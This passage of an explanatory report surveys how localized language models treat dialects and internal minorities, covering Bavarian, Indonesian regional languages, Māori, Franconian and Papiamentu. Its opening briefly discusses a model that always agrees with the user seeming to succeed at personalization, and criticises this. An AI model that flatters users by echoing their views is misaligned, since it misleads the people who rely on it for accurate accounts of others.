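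Whether such agreement counts as a failure depends on how one defines steerable pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) includes adapting to an individual user's values in the definition. By that definition, a model that always agrees with the user could appear to succeed. Wu and Bodhwani treat personalization as a separate goal, because predicting what one user wants does not show that a model represents a group. Agreeing with the user would not help a model on a test that compares its account of a community with the members' own survey answers.

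Members of minorities often need to hear views they don't share. For example, someone preparing to meet a partner's parents from another community needs an accurate account of what those parents may expect. A model also should not assume that users agree with their own community, since members of minorities disagree among themselves too.

### Have localized models adopted these methods?

The main text of Wu and Bodhwani's survey names no localized model in public use that uses any of these methods. The closest work it describes is experimental, including a project that fine-tuned a model to reflect values in China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka. That project selects values by country, so it doesn't distinguish between groups within Indonesia.

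Developers of a model like Sahabat-AI could prepare most easily by recording which preference judgements come from the same annotator. They could then look for groups later, as MaxMin-RLHF does, without asking about anyone's religion or ethnicity. Modular Pluralism would be harder to use for Indonesia's smallest languages because they have little text. Demographic Pluralism could use public statistics, but checking its results would require a survey with enough respondents from each group. It also predicts answers to multiple-choice questions, so developers would still have to decide how a chatbot should use those predictions.

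Wu and Bodhwani propose a test that would suit a localized model better than comparison with a national average. Researchers would put the same disputed question to several well-sampled groups, collect their views, and ask members of each group which ones they consider reasonable. A model would score well by covering the views that a group's members consider reasonable and leaving out those that none of them support, including stereotypes common among outsiders.

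## Does a separate model for a smaller community solve the problem?

A model built for a smaller community can handle that community's language better than larger models do. But the community usually has a dominant dialect and minorities of its own, so the same problem can return on a smaller scale.

### Adding Bavarian to a German model

Bavarian is a group of dialects spoken in southern Germany and Austria. Hoffmann, John and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-GENBA-10B*, describe how they adapted Llama 3.1 for English, German and Bavarian. They first added eight layers to the original model and trained only the new parts, which raised its size from 8 to 10 billion parameters. They then adjusted the whole model in post-training. Bavarian's share of the data was very different in the two stages:

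| | English | German | Bavarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining, in tokens | 82 billion | 82 billion | 80 million |
| Share | 50% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Instruction pairs | 289,000 | 289,000 | 289,000 |
| Share | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The team had only 20 million tokens of distinct Bavarian text and used about 4,100 times as much German text, so it repeated the Bavarian four times. Much of the Bavarian came from the Bavarian Wikipedia and from web pages that a language-identification program had picked out. The team left out Facebook groups where people write in Bavarian, one of which had 16,000 members, partly to avoid copyright problems, so the training data contained little casual writing.

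After continued pretraining, the model came fourth in Bavarian among models of similar size, apparently behind Gemma 2, the Swiss model Apertus and Llama 3.1 itself. After post-training it came first, ahead of Gemma 2 and Apertus. Much of that improvement probably came from the Bavarian example answers used in post-training. Google's Gemini Flash had translated them, so the localized model learned a lot of its Bavarian from a general-purpose one.

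The finished model still scored below Gemma 2 in German but above it in Bavarian, so its gap between the two must be smaller than Gemma 2's. That is a good result for Bavarian speakers, although a comparison with Llama 3.1 after similar post-training would be a better test of localization.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the model on German versions of English exams that had been translated into Bavarian, but they don't say who or what did the translating, or whether Bavarian speakers checked it. If a program translated both the tests and the training examples, the model may have learned an artificial Bavarian that is closer to the language of the tests than to what people speak. The exams are also mostly multiple-choice, so they don't show how well the model writes Bavarian.

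### Eleven regional languages in Indonesia

An earlier project, *Komodo* (Owen, Tripathi and colleagues, 2024), tried to cover many small languages with one model. It adapted Llama 2 for Indonesian, English and 11 of Indonesia's regional languages, nearly three times as many as Sahabat-AI covered in 2025. Besides Javanese and Sundanese, it covered Acehnese, Balinese, Banjarese, Buginese, Dayak Ngaju, Lampungnese, Madurese, Minangkabau and Toba Batak. The team, from the company Yellow.ai, wanted to reach people outside Java, in regions where schools tend to be weaker.

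Some of the training text alternated between languages, so the model had to use a sentence in one language to predict the next sentence in another. The team also added about 3,000 whole words to the tokenizer's vocabulary, a third of them from regional languages. This cut the average number of tokens per word in those languages from 2.66 to 2.00.

Komodo did best at recognizing whether a sentence was positive, negative or neutral. It was right 79.3 percent of the time across Indonesian and ten regional languages, compared with 66.1 percent for the version of GPT-4 available then. It ranked first in Acehnese, Buginese, Dayak Ngaju, Madurese and Toba Batak. Its developers had also trained it to translate using material from the same collection as the test sentences, which may have helped. GPT-4 did far better on school exam questions, scoring 69.8 percent to Komodo's 43.2, so a small model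 can be good at classifying sentences in a neglected language and still be a poor source of knowledge for its speakers.

Owen and colleagues also gave an unmodified Llama 2 the same post-training as Komodo. It averaged 68.9 across their tasks, compared with 72.6 for Komodo, so the extra pretraining on Indonesian and regional text added less than 4 points. General models have improved greatly since 2024, so Komodo's lead in Acehnese or Buginese may have disappeared. Nile-Chat's results in Egyptian Arabic also showed that a narrow focus doesn't guarantee a large lead.

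### Māori technology under Māori control

Some communities want control over the technology as much as better answers. Only 4.3 percent of New Zealanders are fluent in te reo Māori, the Māori language. ChatGPT can already write the language, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted by Pam (2026), in *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech’s Values*. But ChatGPT uses the standardized form taught in schools and heard on national television, while the *iwi* (tribes) have their own dialects.

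The University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025) describes a computer voice that speaks the dialect of the Waikato-Maniapoto region. Kingsley Eng, a master's student supervised by Te Taka Keegan, created it using thousands of sentences that a local language expert read aloud. The system reads out existing text, so it can fix the pronunciation of an answer but not the wording. Other iwi can use it as a template for their own dialects.

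Google funded the Maori text-to-speech model with an unrestricted gift, but Keegan does not want a company, or even the university, to control it. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), a copy of the IEEE Spectrum article, reports that Keegan has held back a public release and is discussing guardianship of the voice with the Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa iwi. A New Zealand company has donated a year of hosting and computing power. After that, the guardians will need to find money or another donor.

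Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, has a speech-recognition system that is 92 percent accurate for te reo Māori and 82 percent for speech that mixes Māori and English. It built its models only from material that people had agreed to contribute, including about 1,000 hours of recordings, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*. Contributors keep ownership of their data, and a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, forbids using the tools for purposes such as discrimination.

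### From German to Bavarian to Franconian

Franconia is in the north of the state of Bavaria, but its dialects belong to a different group from Bavarian. A model of the Bavarian language therefore does not serve everyone in the state. Hoffmann and colleagues narrowed the model further by treating Bavarian as a single variety, without separating its dialects.

Schüle's satirical paper *Justifying the Need for a Franconian Language Model*, from the University of Bamberg in Franconia, argues that a Bavarian model might marginalize Franconians just as a German model marginalizes Bavarians. It proposes a model that refuses to answer in standard German and quizzes users about beer to keep Bavarians out. At least one of its language examples is wrong, translating *praktisch* ("practical") as "butter". The paper reports no experiments, so it can't show that any Bavarian model has harmed Franconians.

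The argument for building separate models for smaller communities has no obvious stopping point. Schüle divides Franconian into Lower, Middle and Upper Franconian, so a Franconian model could favour one of these over the others. Franconian also has no fixed spelling. Choosing a standard spelling would make training easier but would turn some people's usual spelling into an error.

A model for a smaller community also has less text to learn from, so at some point speakers are better served by a model that has learned from related dialects. This may already be true of Franconian. Sahabat-AI improved in Madurese without any dedicated Madurese data, and Bavarian text might help a model with Franconian in the same way. Franconian speakers could then gain from a Bavarian model and still fall further behind Bavarian speakers. Testing Llama 3.1 and Llama-GENBA on the same questions in both dialects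 would show whether this happens.

Schüle jokes about a model that prompts users to say where they come from and adapts its dialect to the answer, but the design is sensible. A single model that did this well would remove much of the need for a separate one in every valley, provided its developers had some text from each place.

### Rights for a group and rights within it

Political philosophers have argued about a similar problem since the 1990s. When a state gives rights to a minority group, the group's most powerful members often exercise them. Leslie Green's chapter *Internal Minorities and their Rights* (1994) is an early discussion of the people who may lose out. Zucker, a legal scholar, lists women, children, gay people, members of lower castes and people on low incomes among those whom a minority group can oppress. Susan Moller Okin gave the best-known version of the argument, warning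 that protecting a minority culture can also protect men's power over women within it.

Will Kymlicka, who defends minority rights, distinguishes two things a group might ask for: external protections, which shield it from decisions by the wider society, and internal restrictions, which limit what its own members may do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Québec's limits on the use of English, meant to protect French, as an example of the first, and a Pueblo membership rule that excludes the children of women who marry outside the group as an example of the second.

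Te Hiku's ban on using its tools for discrimination is close to an external protection. A community board that accepted only one dialect as correct would impose something like an internal restriction, even if the same licence allowed both. Chang warns in the paper on Hakka that checks by "the community" may favour recognized experts, dominant varieties and people with better access to technology.

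The debate about language rights leaves out a similar problem. *The rights of internal linguistic minorities* (2005), a chapter by the political theorist Alan Patten, contrasts "nation-builders", who want to spread one language throughout a state, with "language maintainers", who want to preserve vulnerable ones. A nation-builder might fund only an Indonesian model, while a language maintainer might fund a Javanese one. But the Javanese model could be built around the speech of one city, so supporting language maintenance doesn't settle which form of the language to maintain.

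None of this shows that outsiders would do better. Kymlicka (1998) argues in *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice* that individual rights alone can't protect national minorities from injustice. In one of his examples, a government encourages members of the majority to settle in a minority's homeland until they outnumber the minority there, without violating anyone's individual rights. Similarly, an AI company can give every user the same access and privacy and still offer Māori speakers only the standardized form of their language.

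Keegan says that support in someone else's dialect is better than none, but that young people connect more strongly with their own. Keegan also says Māori can't rely on a large international company to save their language when there are thousands of others, because "the people that most care about the language are the language speakers themselves". A local group may favour its own dialect, but it at least knows the others exist, and neighbours who speak them can complain to it in person.

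This is a good argument for control by the group rather than by outsiders, but its strength depends on what dissenters within the group can do. If Franconians could copy and retrain a Bavarian model, they would not need Munich's permission. Llama-GENBA's initial release went only to approved academic and non-profit organizations, under a non-commercial licence, so an ordinary group of speakers would find it hard to copy and retrain. Restrictions that exclude large companies can also exclude smaller groups with less legal help.

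Chang's alternative, "mainstreaming without homogenization", aims to let people use a minority language in more parts of life while preserving the legitimate differences within it and the community's authority over its use. Chang doesn't oppose all standardization, since shared spelling helps teachers and people sometimes ask for standard wording. The harm comes when a model replaces a local form that nobody asked it to change. Chang suggests testing for this by having models rewrite texts from several dialects and scoring separately whether each rewrite keeps the meaning and whether it keeps the dialect.

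### Do gaps in AI change which language people use?

No study described here shows that poor AI support has caused a community to lose its language. Researchers have identified older causes for the loss of Hakka in Taiwan. Chang cites national surveys from 2004, 2011 and 2016 that link the loss to television, migration out of Hakka areas and marriages between Hakka and non-Hakka parents.

Chang hypothesises that AI could add a feedback loop. If people switch to Mandarin because a model handles Hakka badly, they may write less Hakka, which leaves less text for training the next model. Chang points out that people's corrections or new data collection could interrupt this loop.

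The most direct evidence about behaviour comes from the Caribbean. Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bilingual*, studied 42 students at universities in Curaçao and Aruba, where many people use Dutch, English, Spanish and a local creole, called Papiamentu in Curaçao and Papiamento in Aruba. The students reported which language they preferred in each setting:

| Setting | Most common choice | Share of students |
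|---|---|---|
| Friends | Papiamentu or Papiamento | 83.3% |
| Family | Papiamentu or Papiamento | 73.8% |
| University | Dutch | 59.5% |
| AI systems | English | 66.7% |

English was the most common choice only with AI. Before answering these questions, each student had two five-minute conversations with a general model, either GPT-5.5 or Llama 4 Maverick. English was the main language in both, but students used the creole or Spanish in 15 percent of messages about university life and 24 percent of messages about local food and culture. That difference could be due to chance.

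The chatbot always opened in English, which may have encouraged students to reply in English, although they knew they could use any language. Bush and colleagues suggest that students may also have expected the chatbot to handle Papiamentu badly, but did not test this. The study recorded which language students chose on only one occasion, so it can't show whether they now speak less Papiamentu at home.

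How well a model handles a language matters to some users. In *Intergenerational AI Literacy in Korean Immigrant Families* (2025), most of the teenagers interviewed said they used AI only in English, even when they spoke Korean at home. One said that "Korean sometimes gives weird answers", but another used English mainly because their work and life were in the United States. A model with better Korean might persuade the first teenager to use it in Korean, but it might not change the second's choice.

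AI may also be changing the words people choose within a language. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that words GPT-4.1 uses more often than people do have become more common in news writing, while comparable words have not.

Evidence that AI can revive a language is at least as thin. The Waikato researchers hope the voice they built will help young people grow up hearing their own dialect, but they had not released it publicly by May 2026, so nobody could yet measure its effect. Researchers could test whether AI helps by randomly assigning Papiamentu speakers to a chatbot that handles the language well or one that handles it badly, with both opening in Papiamentu. They could then compare how much Papiamentu each group used with the chatbot and, months later, with other people.

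### Three remedies compared

A community that wants better AI in its language can build its own model, make an add-on for a shared one, or publish data that any developer can use.

Add-ons are cheap because they change so little. Komodo's developers used a common method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A language model stores its numbers in large grids. If one grid has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves them alone and trains two thin grids instead, for example one of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096. Multiplying these two together gives a full-sized grid of adjustments, which the program adds to the original:

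new grid = original grid + (4,096 × 16 grid) × (16 × 4,096 grid)

The thin grids together contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1 percent as many as the original. Bavarian and Franconian speakers could each have an add-on like this for the same shared model.

| Remedy | Cost | Control | Main risk for smaller groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model | High: Llama-GENBA needed 66 days on one specialized machine and 35 megawatt-hours, what ten European households use in a year | The developers choose the data, the tests and who may use the model | They choose one dialect, and can't afford to keep up with general models |
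| Add-on to a shared model | Lower: Komodo needed eight Nvidia processors for about two weeks | The community can own the add-on, but somebody else chose what the shared model learned | The add-on must be retrained when a better shared model comes out |
| Open data | Little computing, but people must still record, write and check the material | Very little after publication | Developers ignore the data, or use it in ways the speakers oppose |

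Llama-GENBA trained on far more text than Komodo, so the first two costs are not a fair comparison of the methods. Neither cost includes what Meta spent on the starting models.

An add-on looks like the best option for a community that can gather some text but can't afford a large project. It is also the best response to the Franconian problem, since a dissatisfied group can make another add-on without rebuilding everything. Open data makes more sense for people who mainly want to use the best general models. Apertus was trained on more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh, and Llama-GENBA did not beat it before post-training, even in Bavarian.

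### Who owns the data?

All three remedies need data, and two new efforts aim to supply it. The Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI), which promotes a multilingual internet, published a framework for communities that want to know how much data their language needs. In *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI* (2026), CODI says that a language needs technical readiness, accurate cultural representation and community governance together, and that translation alone doesn't represent the people who speak it.

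*MVD Progression Roadmap* (McNulty, 2026), a draft from April, proposes a framework in which a community first chooses whether to make its language searchable, build tools such as translation and speech recognition, or train generative AI. The framework then lists the data, cultural checks and governance that the choice requires, and what is still missing. A community worried about surveillance could therefore stop at search. But the draft treats "the community" as a single decision-maker, though speakers of different dialects may want different things.

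The second effort is much larger. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation announced a coalition of 60 partners, including Google, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, AI Singapore, Sunbird AI and CODI. The coalition aims to enable an estimated 3.4 billion people to use AI in their own language and voice within five years, according to the foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*. The partners plan to share data under open licences, create tests and build tools that any developer can use.

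A target based on the number of people favours large languages, as does companies' search for customers. But some partners do pay attention to variation within languages. ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026) reports that Google is funding the collection of more than 150,000 hours of speech from every district of India, partly to capture dialects.

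Consent is harder to reconcile with openness. The coalition promises to protect privacy, consent and "data sovereignty", but also to make non-proprietary data "open to every builder". A fully open licence lets anyone reuse the data, including for the kinds of discrimination that Te Hiku's licence forbids. Once a company has trained a model on someone's recordings, removing the recordings from the dataset does not undo their effect on the model. The coalition's chief organizer, Gates Foundation head Mark Suzman, said at the launch that its governance was still being worked out.

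Indigenous groups have reasons to want those details settled first. *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika*, an article about Te Hiku Media, says others have often exploited Indigenous knowledge and data without consent, payment or recognition. E.M. Lewis-Jong, who runs the Mozilla Data Collective, calls training on text scraped from the internet the "original sin" of many AI tools. The collective instead lets communities share datasets on their own terms.

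Asking each speaker for permission may not be enough. A Māori commentator quoted by The Spinoff says that information about a family or tribe is collective, and that individual ownership of it is a European idea. On that view, a speaker can't consent alone to the use of a story that belongs to the whole tribe. But the people who give consent for a group may belong to its dominant part. A data agreement could reduce this risk by letting speakers of each dialect refuse or withdraw their own recordings, whatever the group decides.
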